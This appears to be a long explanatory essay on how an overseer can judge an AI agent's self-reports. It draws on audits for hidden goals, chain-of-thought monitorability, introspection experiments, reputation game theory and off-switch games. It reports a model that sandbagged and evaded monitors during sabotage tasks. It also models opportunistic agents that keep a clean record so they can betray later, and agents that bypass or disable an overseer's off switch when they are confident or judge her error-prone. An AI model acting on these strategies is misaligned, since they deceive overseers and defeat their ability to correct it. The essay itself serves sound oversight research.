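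An overseer can use these rates to work out how much an unsuccessful search should reassure her. Suppose she puts the chance of a hidden goal at 10%, and can test every suspicion and dismiss the false ones. The formula for a report of "no fault" also applies here, with m as the share of hidden goals that the audit misses.

| Audit | Success rate | Chance of a hidden goal if the audit finds none |
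|---|---|---|
| Average across tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Conversation alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |

Only the last figure is below the 1.96% at which the housing overseer could let her agent continue. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents and had seen only suitable denials. The hardest had learned from demonstrations, and training had penalised their confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which models are closest to future frontier systems. They suspect planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training, in which case all the success rates would be too high for the overseer's purpose.

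Running the same audit again helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every audit had a 35.5% chance of success, five independent attempts would find 89% of hidden behaviours. But some behaviours are much harder to find by conversation. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing particular laws, and the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts. At that rate, five attempts would have a 28% chance of finding it. A different tool, which supplied the first words of many of the model's answers, found it in 15 of 16 attempts.

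The investigator also caught the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers by changing its method. It rarely noticed anything in conversation, so it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages instead of its own. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. The investigator identified the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

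### Reading the agent's reasoning

Researchers call a model's chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Plunkett and colleagues point out that chains of thought aren't always faithful, and that most tests of faithfulness check whether a model volunteers the main influences on its answer. A model may fail such a test and still be able to name an influence when asked.

The housing overseer can also use her four versions of the damp request to test whether the agent's reasoning is faithful, with little extra work. If the request falls 19 places when the repair gets longer, but the agent discusses only children in its reasoning and never mentions repair time, it has left out the main cause of the fall. If it does mention repair time, she has learned of a factor that the agent omitted from its one-line explanation.

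Evidence from a model's written reasoning may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post that quotes OpenAI's fuller report on the model, shows that monitorability also declined in the company's standard tests.

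OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Its tests indicate that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But if the monitor relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of that improvement could be due to the reasoning revealing less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely only on its chain of thought.

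### Whether models know their own reasons

A model that explains its choice may have some access to what went on inside it. It may also infer a plausible reason from the situation or its own earlier words, as an outsider would. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own output, and it must have registered the state before putting it into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

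To test the others, Lindsey changed a model's internal state. He recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that represented the concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

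Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It reported no injected thought in any of 100 trials without an injection, so its positive reports were much more informative than its denials. Sometimes it denied noticing anything while the concept visibly affected its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it said it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The question's wording also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested introspection.

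Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether an agent knows why it acted. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text it could see, which supports the view that models have some privileged access to their own states. But the explanation was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

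*Latent Introspection* adds that a model's answers can understate what it detects. The researchers injected one of nine concepts earlier in a conversation and recovered up to 52% of the information needed to identify it. In some cases the model's answers showed no sign of detection, but its intermediate processing did. An agent may therefore report that it noticed nothing even when the information is present inside it.

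Plunkett and colleagues offer evidence of self-knowledge that doesn't rely on injections. The original models couldn't guess the planted weights, so the trained models weren't just relying on common sense about condos. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which models learned to predict their own answers better than other models could predict them. But a model might do that by working out its answer internally and then describing it, in which case the overseer would learn nothing about the reasons behind the answer.

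Other findings fit the view that models infer their reasons afterwards. Lindsey notes that models sometimes misdescribe how they do calculations. He also notes that their training data contain many examples of people describing their own thoughts, which a model can imitate without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to state those weights without introspection. Since the models in *AI Revealed Preferences* shared many preferences, a model could describe its own quite accurately from general knowledge of what AI models tend to prefer.

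Whether an agent knows its own reasons or only guesses at them matters when it weighs considerations in an unusual way. An agent that guesses will name the reasons a sensible housing officer would have, and it will be right as long as it ranks requests as that officer would. In that case, the guess is as useful as real self-knowledge to someone who only wants accurate reports. But if training has left the agent with a preference for quick repairs, it will still say "children's health" and may not know that this is false.

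## What a record of honest reports proves and what it should earn

Suppose the housing overseer has checked 20 of the agent's reports on small matters, such as how many tenants it had phoned, and found them all true. She is now thinking of letting the agent rank the winter's damp complaints without a clerk reviewing its rankings. With the same stakes as before, V = 1 and L = 50, she should stop the agent if the chance of the loss is above 1.96%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is opportunistic, in which case it will cause the loss if she leaves it running.

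How much the 20 reports should reassure her depends on how often an opportunistic agent lies about small matters. Call that rate r. If a faithful agent always passes the checks, then after n true reports

P(opportunistic | n true reports) = 0.1(1 − r)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − r)ⁿ)

An overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is opportunistic. An opportunistic agent that lies 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 checks in a row, so if her agent passes them all, her estimate falls to 1.3% and she can let it run. But her estimate stays at 10% if an opportunistic agent would never lie about small matters, because it would be certain to pass checks on them.

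| How often an opportunistic agent lies about small matters | Chance the agent is opportunistic after 20 true reports | True reports needed to get below 1.96% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.13% | 8 |
| 10% | 1.3% | 17 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 34 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 171 |
| Never | 10% | No number is enough |

Only lies that a check would catch count towards r, so the overseer learns nothing from reports she never checks. If her checks miss half of all lies, an agent that lies 10% of the time passes as often as one that lies 5% of the time under perfect checks, and she needs 34 true reports instead of 17.

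She also doesn't know r. Suppose half of all opportunistic agents lie about small matters 10% of the time and the other half, the careful ones, never do. Twenty true reports then lower her estimate to 5.9%, and even an endless run of them could not lower it below 5.3%. A long enough record can bring her estimate below 1.96% only if careful agents make up less than 18% of the opportunistic ones. The same break-even rate applied to reports of "no fault", because a record is also a test, and it fails to detect the careful agents.

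### Why an opportunistic agent may be honest about small matters

Suppose a lie about a phone call would gain the agent 1 point, while control of the winter's damp complaints would be worth 100. If the overseer catches it lying, she will never give it that job, so the lie is worth the risk only if its chance of being caught is below 1%. The more an opportunistic agent hopes to gain later, the more careful it should be now, so the agents with the most to gain from a betrayal may have the cleanest records.

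*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how one party decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, but the theory also describes situations in which the party gains by exploiting its reputation. As *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) summarizes such games, an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

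Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that trust-building typically comes first and exploitation then destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy who may have a source of secret information avoids acting on it for a while to seem ignorant, and the target becomes less guarded.

A record can still provide some evidence about agents that plan ahead, because they can't all gain by waiting. In the first week of a two-week game, an agent reports on a small matter. A lie gains it 1 point but gets it switched off. If it tells the truth, the overseer decides whether to give it the winter job, which is worth 10 points to an opportunistic agent.

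If every opportunistic agent told the truth in the first week, a true report would leave the overseer's estimate at 10%. She would refuse to hand over the job, so the agents would have done better to lie and take their 1 point. If every opportunistic agent lied, a true report would prove that the agent was faithful, so the overseer would always hand over the job after seeing one. An opportunistic agent would then do better to tell the truth.

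In equilibrium, 82% of opportunistic agents lie in the first week and 18% wait. A true report lowers the chance that the agent is opportunistic to exactly 1.96%, at which the overseer does equally well on average by giving it the job or stopping it. She gives it the job one time in ten, so waiting is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 point to an opportunistic agent, the same as lying at once. Most of the opportunistic agents have been exposed by then, but the overseer gains nothing on average by relying on the record for the winter job, and she turns away nine out of ten faithful agents. If the job were worth 100 points to an opportunistic agent, she would have to turn away 99 in 100.

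This calculation assumes an agent that knows the overseer's threshold and plans around it. An AI agent may instead misreport out of habit, in which case a clean record is better evidence. The agents in the file-review tests, which misreported most of their incomplete reviews, did not seem to be building a reputation, but those tests offered no later reward for being trusted.

The overseer can learn more by checking reports about the kind of work she wants to hand over. She could have the agent rank damp complaints for a month while clerks rank the same complaints separately. An opportunistic agent that doesn't know about the clerks has as much to gain by lying during that month as it would afterwards.

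### When a reputation for honesty pays

The overseer needs to learn whether she can trust the agent. If the agent is faithful, it needs to convince her of that, and keeping its word may not be enough.

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a long-lived player that deals with a series of short-lived ones. In each period, the long-lived player announces what it will do and then acts. It is either honest or opportunistic. The honest type chooses its announcements strategically but always does what it announced, while the opportunistic type can do something else. Both types want the same outcomes. The short-lived players know only the current announcement and whether the long-lived player kept its word in each earlier period.

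In the paper's main example, a firm can provide high or low quality, and its customers decide whether to trust it. High quality is cheap to provide in some periods and expensive in others, and only the firm knows which.

| Quality and customer's choice | Firm's payoff, low cost | Firm's payoff, high cost | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, trusts | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| High, does not trust | −1 | −3 | 0 |
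| Low, trusts | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Low, does not trust | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose high quality costs little to provide in 75% of periods. A firm with a reputation for always providing high quality must provide it even when the cost is high, so it earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 on average. A firm with a reputation for honesty can announce high quality when the cost is low and low quality when the cost is high. Customers trust it in the first case and stay away in the second, so it earns 0.75 on average.

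The firm can fail to gain that reputation even if it never breaks its word. Suppose customers believe only an opportunistic firm would announce high quality, and that it would then deliver low quality. An honest firm that announced high quality would lose its customers' trust, so it announces low quality and delivers it, period after period, and earns nothing. Its record is perfect, but an opportunistic firm would do the same, so customers never learn which type they face and never see anything that contradicts their suspicion.

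Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this trap. Suppose that in 1% of periods the firm can provide only high quality, perhaps because a regulator is inspecting it, and in another 1% it can provide only low quality, perhaps because a key worker is ill. Customers don't know which periods these are. An honest firm must now sometimes announce high quality, so the announcement can't prove that the firm is opportunistic. Whenever customers doubt an announcement and the firm keeps its word, its reputation improves, because an opportunistic firm would probably have broken its word. This can happen only a limited number of times before customers believe the firm's announcements. A sufficiently patient firm can absorb the early losses, and with these numbers it earns at least 0.725 in every equilibrium.

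They extend the result to reports on work already done, which are closer to an agent's self-reports. The firm chooses its effort, learns the product's quality, and reports that quality to the customer. If luck also affects quality, so that any level of effort can lead to any level of quality, a patient firm can again benefit from being believed. If effort alone determines quality, the trap can return. In the housing case, the agent's weeks go well partly by chance, and even a careless agent has some good ones. The overseer therefore has less reason to treat "this week went well" as a sign that the agent is opportunistic.

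Honest players sometimes break their word by accident. The housing agent may promise a tenant a visit on Tuesday before it learns that the crew's van has broken down. Fudenberg and colleagues find that such accidents may lower the honest player's reputation on average, even though it keeps every promise it can. The player can still secure nearly the full payoff if accidents are rare enough and both types occasionally make each announcement by mistake.

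The result gives an overseer limited reassurance, because it guarantees the payoff to both honest and opportunistic firms. After a long run of kept promises, customers can be confident that the firm is either honest, or opportunistic but keeping its word most of the time. That is enough for a customer who risks 2 points on one purchase, but it is poor assurance for the city, which would lose 50 points from a single exception.

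### Agents that spend a reputation and rebuild it

A long run of true reports after a lie may not be a sign of reform, although most people would read it as one. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that reading. In its model, the sender suffers a psychological penalty whenever it says something false, like the penalty k that the condition for admitting a mistake can include. The receivers don't know how large the penalty is.

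To apply his model to the housing department, suppose that each week a different duty manager reads the agent's advice on whether to skip the clerks' check. Skipping is safe in 30% of weeks, so without advice the manager would always check. The agent gains 1 whenever a manager skips the check and loses k whenever its advice is false. Every possible k is below 1, so every agent would lie to a manager who believed whatever it said. Each manager can see all the past advice and whether it was right.

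Let p be the share of safe weeks and K the highest lying cost that the managers think possible. Pei proves that the most a patient agent can earn on average is

p × [1 + (K − k) / (2p + K(1 − 2p))]

If the managers knew the agent's lying cost, K would equal k and the agent could earn at most 0.3. If its lying cost is 0.2 but the managers think it might be 0.8, the agent can earn almost 0.5, because they allow for the possibility that it is more honest than it is.

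As K approaches 1, the agent's best payoff approaches 0.54, which is what it would get if it could commit to advising the managers to skip in every safe week and in three of every seven unsafe weeks. Half of its advice to skip would then be false, the largest share at which the managers would still follow it, and they would gain nothing from having an adviser.

In the equilibria that Pei constructs, every kind of agent sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth while the managers are still learning about it. The kind with the highest lying cost tells the truth most often. Since even that kind lies, one false report damages an agent's reputation without ruining it, and the agent can rebuild it with true reports and then lie again. During this learning phase, agents with lower lying costs are certain to lie only when the managers are almost sure they are dealing with the most honest kind.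 A long run of true reports after a lie may therefore mean that the agent will soon lie again.

According to Pei, a dishonest agent can be worse off when those who receive its reports think some agents are so averse to lying that no gain would make them lie. Moderately ethical agents can then do well by imitating these agents, which limits how often they are willing to lie. Agents with little aversion to lying rely on others' occasional lies as cover for their own, so they have fewer opportunities to lie.

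### Whether the overseer would really stop listening

An overseer might try to keep the agent honest by warning that after one lie she will never listen to it again. The threat seems strong enough if the agent values its influence, but Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, question whether she would carry it out. They compare her to a parent who tells a child that nobody believes a liar. Once the child has lied, the parent doesn't really want to ignore everything the child says, and both would be better off agreeing to start again. A child who foresees this has less reason to fear the threat.

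Kivinen and Kuzmics study a decision-maker with only one source of advice, such as a minister who depends on a senior official and can't dismiss him. They require that the two sides never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of their arrangement. Under this condition, a decision-maker whose interests conflict with the adviser's can't get close to the result she would get if he always told the truth and she acted on it.

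Their simplest example shows why. Suppose the overseer decides each week whether to skip the clerks' check, and skipping is right in one week out of three. She scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the agent scores 1 whenever she skips. If the agent is truthful and she follows its advice, she averages 1 and it averages 1/3. If she ignores it and checks every week, she averages 2/3 and it averages 0. Ignoring the agent lowers both averages, so after a lie they would both rather go back to truthful advice that she follows.

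A credible punishment has to leave her at least as well off as she was before the lie. The agent must therefore have some privilege in normal times that she can take away. Suppose she normally skips the check in a share z of weeks, whatever the agent says, and follows its advice in the rest. She then averages 1 − 2z/3, and a truthful agent averages 1/3 + 2z/3. To punish a lie, she insists on the check in a share w of weeks, whatever the agent says, and follows its advice in the others. If it is truthful during the punishment, she averages 1 − w/3. The most the agent could get in that period, by always telling her to skip, is 1 − w. The punishment must satisfy two conditions:

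1 − w/3 ≥ 1 − 2z/3, so w ≤ 2z

1 − w < 1/3 + 2z/3, so w > 2/3 − 2z/3

Both can hold only if z is greater than 1/4, so the overseer has to let the agent have its way in more than a quarter of weeks regardless of the facts. That leaves her with less than 5/6 instead of 1.

She would then skip a necessary check in more than one week in six. In the example, a needless check and a missed danger are equally bad, so this rate may be acceptable in a dispute about paperwork. It would be far too high where a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a smooth week does good.

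Repeated dealings can still improve on a single conversation. Kivinen and Kuzmics also apply their condition to the game in which the agent wants b more freedom than is safe. With b = 0.1, the overseer's average loss is 0.031 in the best one-off conversation. In a long relationship, under the efficient arrangements that survive renegotiation, the agent reports the safe share exactly and the overseer grants that share plus less than half of the extra 0.1 the agent wants, which keeps her loss below 0.0025.

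The result depends on the punishment also hurting the overseer. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's counterexample, the decision-maker has two actions in each situation that are equally good for her, but one is very bad for the adviser. She can punish him without hurting herself, so the threat is credible and she can get the full truth. The housing overseer comes closer to that position if she keeps the clerks, or a second agent that can take over. If a month of ranking by hand would not hurt her, she has no reason to forgive a lie early.

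### When honest agents shade their reports

All of these models treat lying as a problem with agents whose aims differ from the overseer's. Morris shows that concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. His example is a social scientist who advises a policymaker. She isn't racist and cares only about good policy, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong so that he will listen to her later.

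A faithful housing agent could face the same choice. Suppose it concludes that ranking without clerks is safe this week. An agent that just wants more freedom would also say "safe". The faithful agent may worry that if it reports this, the overseer will ignore a warning about damp next month.

We can calculate the effect using Morris's model. Suppose safe and unsafe weeks are equally common, and the agent's private evidence is right 90% of the time. A faithful agent reports what its evidence shows, and a biased one always says "safe". After each week, the overseer learns whether the week was safe and updates her trust in the agent.

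| The agent's report | Trust afterwards, if it was 90% | Trust afterwards, if it was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe", whether right or wrong | 100% | 100% |
| "Safe", and the week was safe | 89% | 47% |
| "Safe", and the week was unsafe | 47% | 9% |

Saying "safe" lowers the agent's reputation even when it is right, and saying "unsafe" raises it even when it is wrong. A faithful agent that sees a safe week must therefore weigh this week's decision against its influence over the next one. With Morris's squared losses and an overseer who is 90% sure the agent is faithful, it should lie only if the next decision matters about 96 times as much as this one. If she is only 50% sure, the next decision needs to matter only about 14 times as much. A more suspicious overseer thus gives a faithful agent more reason to mislead her.

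Morris finds that faithful agents defeat their own purpose when they work harder to look different from biased ones. As faithful agents say "unsafe" more often, the word carries less information. Saying "safe" also becomes less persuasive and more damaging to an agent's reputation, so biased agents stop saying it too. If reputation matters enough, both kinds of agent end up sending the same messages and the overseer learns nothing.

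Morris weighs this loss against two benefits of concern for reputation. It makes biased advisers exaggerate less, and it helps the decision-maker learn which kind of adviser she has. Any of the three effects can be the largest. In some cases, the decision-maker would do better if she could commit to ignoring what the first round taught her about the adviser. The housing overseer could approximate this by judging the agent only on whether its statements were accurate, not on whether an ambitious agent would have made them. In the table, that would mean giving it no credit for saying "unsafe" when the week was safe.

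The distortion also affects the record she uses to judge the agent. If she counts cautious reports as signs of honesty, an agent that understates how much it can safely do will look more trustworthy than one that reports accurately.

### Correction that doesn't depend on the record

An overseer might check an agent less because of its good record, or the agent might claim that the record gives it the right to refuse correction. A person can support less checking and still reject that right.

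Anthropic takes roughly this position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to place a very high priority on not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even when Claude is confident in its own judgement. One reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have mistaken values without knowing it. Another is that Anthropic wants people to be able to trust a model even though they lack the evidence it has about itself. Anthropic also intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

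The 20-report example supports the second reason. Even if a faithful agent knows that it is faithful, its record looks the same to the overseer as that of an opportunistic agent that never lies about small matters. If agents could refuse correction after 20 true reports, both would gain that right, and the opportunistic agent would have more use for it. A faithful agent that keeps accepting correction loses something only when the overseer is wrong to intervene.

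Those mistakes are the main drawback of the position. In the two-week game, the overseer turned away nine out of ten faithful agents with clean records, and each time the city lost a winter of well-ordered repairs. An overseer may also be careless or have bad motives, and an agent that accepts correction regardless of its record offers no protection against her. But letting agents resist once they had earned enough trust would not solve this, because how an agent reported in the past has nothing to do with whether a particular correction is a mistake.

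The overseer can still take the record into account when deciding whether to intervene. If she has good evidence that the agent is reliable, she should stop it less often. The position requires only that the agent would accept being stopped if she did intervene.

### Oversight that relaxes as an agent proves reliable

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent and an overseer could learn when supervision is worth the trouble. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to "play" (carry out the action) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

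| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible, so safety depends on whether the agent is willing to submit to oversight.

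They prove that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the human can't lose by it. One condition is that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. If the agent gains 3 by playing, the potential rises by 3. The human's payoff also changes by 3, plus any separate effect the switch has on the human. The other condition is that this separate effect isn't negative, so the human gets no independent benefit from being asked.

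The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same payoff. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also show that if the agent's and the human's long-run payoffs never differ by more than δ, an agent that gains more than 2δ by playing also makes the human better off. With δ = 1, a gain of 3 for the agent means a gain of at least 1 for the human.

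Another version allows small private differences, of at most κ, in each step's reward. The human can then lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch that benefits the agent, where γ is the weight of each step's payoff relative to the one before. That bound can be very loose. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 40, close to the whole L that the housing overseer worries about.

The overseer therefore can't use these theorems to decide whether to trust an agent with unknown aims. They apply once she knows its aims are close to hers, which is what she hoped to learn from its record. Overman and Bayati designed their model for a different risk, that people trust a cooperative system too much or face more decisions than they can review.

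For that purpose, they propose a shared reward that subtracts large penalties for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. If any safe way of working exists, one of them uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight on its own without making the work unsafe. Someone has to specify which actions are unsafe, so the method has the same gap as confession training for faults that nobody can recognise.

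They first tested the method on a grid where a simulated agent had learned an efficient route to a goal. They then put lava across the route in three places. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, and when overseeing chose a random safe step. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. With those penalties, oversight is worthwhile for a single step if the chance of an unsafe move is above 0.4%. During training, the share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28%.

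The second test used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without being told what to buy or how much. Two copies of a language model, trained separately, played the agent and the human.

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These results show that two models can learn to concentrate oversight where the designers have placed the risks, but not how real supervisors would behave. A tired housing officer, for example, might stop overseeing after a month without incident. Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

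The players also learned from accidents. The agent on the grid walked into the lava many times before it learned to ask, and the overseer can't let her agent learn to ask by misplacing mould complaints. She would have to train it in simulation, or on past requests whose outcomes she already knows.

The way trust develops in these experiments is still useful to her. The players relax oversight for particular kinds of step rather than giving the agent general credit for good behaviour. A housing agent that had ranked hundreds of broken cupboards correctly would earn less oversight on cupboards, but the overseer would keep reviewing its decisions about damp.

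She can set the limits with the threshold she already uses. If q is her estimate that the agent is opportunistic, she can leave it to work alone as long as the possible loss is no more than

L = V × (1 − q)/q

If she starts with no record and a 10% chance that the agent is opportunistic, she can hand over work on which she could lose up to 9 times what she stands to gain. If opportunistic agents lie about small matters 10% of the time, 20 true reports raise that limit to 74 times, enough to hand over the damp complaints. If half of those agents never lie about small matters, the limit rises only to 16 times. If none of them ever lie about small matters, the limit stays at 9 times however long the record is, and she has to keep a clerk on the damp complaints or find another kind of evidence.

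If the developers retrain the agent in March or replace the model it runs on, its reports from February are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Even if the agent keeps the same name, the overseer should move her estimate back towards 10% and check its reports more often again.

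## How honest reports affect an agent's reasons to accept being stopped

An overseer who decides to stop an agent also needs the agent to accept her decision. An agent defers if it waits for that decision and abides by it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason not to defer, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent still has that reason if it wants what the overseer wants but isn't sure what that is.

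Suppose the housing agent is considering moving all routine repairs to the evening, when more tenants are at home. The overseer knows whether this would be good by her standards, and the agent doesn't. It has three options:

1. It makes the change without waiting for her, for example by disabling the off switch. The change is worth U to her.
2. It proposes the change and waits. She either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.
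3. It switches itself off, which is also worth 0.

The agent's incentive to defer, Δ, is the average value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the average over the agent's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the chance that the overseer allows a change worth U. If she never makes a mistake, π(U) is 1 when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem states that in this case

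Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

The first term is what the agent gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is the harm the overseer prevents when the agent waits instead of acting alone. Neither term can be negative, so the agent never loses by waiting. If it thinks the change could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

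Suppose the agent thinks evening repairs are worth +5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it waits, the overseer allows the good change and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is 2 more than acting. The theorem gives the same difference, min{4, 2} = 2.

The agent gains by waiting because the overseer's decision depends on whether the change is good. If lightning switched the agent off half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to protect itself from lightning.

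### Overseers who make mistakes

A real overseer might be tired or misread the proposal. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 5 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 10 × e = 4 − 6e

This is at least 2, the value of acting, only if e is at most 1/3. If e is higher, an agent that cares only about what is good for her does better by ignoring her. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

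Overseers may be more prone to one kind of mistake than another. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the value of waiting for any beliefs the agent might have and any pattern of mistakes. Let f be the chance that the overseer stops a good change, and g the chance that she allows a bad one. In the example, waiting is then worth

4 − 4f − 2g

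If she approves everything, f is 0 and g is 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. An overseer who is too lenient therefore never gives this agent a reason to bypass her. But if she is so strict that she stops more than half of the good changes, the agent does better to bypass her, even if she also catches every bad one.

Honest reports can help by preventing needless stops. Suppose the overseer would stop every bad change, but also 60% of good ones because she doesn't understand them. Waiting is then worth 1.6, so the agent acts alone. If a clear and accurate explanation lowers that share to 20%, waiting is worth 3.2 and the agent defers. But the agent has to expect this improvement, because it decides using its own estimate of her mistakes.

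Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an overseer who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the chance that she allows an action worth U is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means she chooses more randomly. With β = 5, she wrongly stops the change worth +5 27% of the time and wrongly allows the one worth −10 12% of the time, so waiting is worth 2.69. With β = 10, the error rates rise to 38% and 27%, and waiting is worth 1.95, slightly less than acting.

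### Agents that are too sure

The more certain the agent is that its plan is good, the less it gains by waiting. The next table keeps the payoffs at +5 and −10 but varies how likely the agent thinks the good outcome is.

| Chance that the change is good, according to the agent | Gain from waiting for a perfect overseer | Highest error rate e at which it still waits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 33% |
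| 95% | 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is 99% sure will bypass an overseer who gets one decision in 40 wrong. The table gives the agent's own confidence, which may be unjustified. An agent may honestly report that it is 99% sure when changes of this kind turn out well only 80% of the time. Its overconfidence then makes it bypass an overseer it ought to wait for.

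Developers could try to make the agent less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is more uncertain than that, it defers more and achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how an agent learns what a human wants. The human first sends the agent a list of her choices between pairs of options, and she sometimes chooses wrongly when she values two options almost equally. In the paper's example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The agent estimates her tastes from these choices, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, ask her first or do nothing.

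Benavoli and colleagues find that when the human can make mistakes, asking is never the best option for an agent that is certain of the human's tastes. In 1,000 simulated cases, the agent received 30 noisy choices and had to decide what to do. It never asked when it kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes, but it sometimes did when it also tracked how far that estimate might be wrong, even if it calculated the uncertainty only roughly. They conclude that developers shouldn't build such agents on models that give no measure of uncertainty.

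Asking also takes time. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending a message lowers the agent's payoff at all, an agent that is certain will bypass even a human who never makes mistakes. In the housing example, an agent that is 99% sure gains 0.1 by waiting for a perfect overseer. If delaying the repairs loses 0.2, it will act alone. An overseer who wants to be asked should therefore keep the loss from asking small, perhaps by answering quickly.

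### What the agent knows and the overseer doesn't

These calculations assume that the overseer can judge the plan at least as well as the agent, except when she occasionally makes a mistake. But overseers rely on self-reports because agents often know things the overseers don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information.

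In the File Deletion Game, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Both players get the payoff below if the code runs, and 0 if it doesn't.

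| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits and can't tell the user which code it has. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

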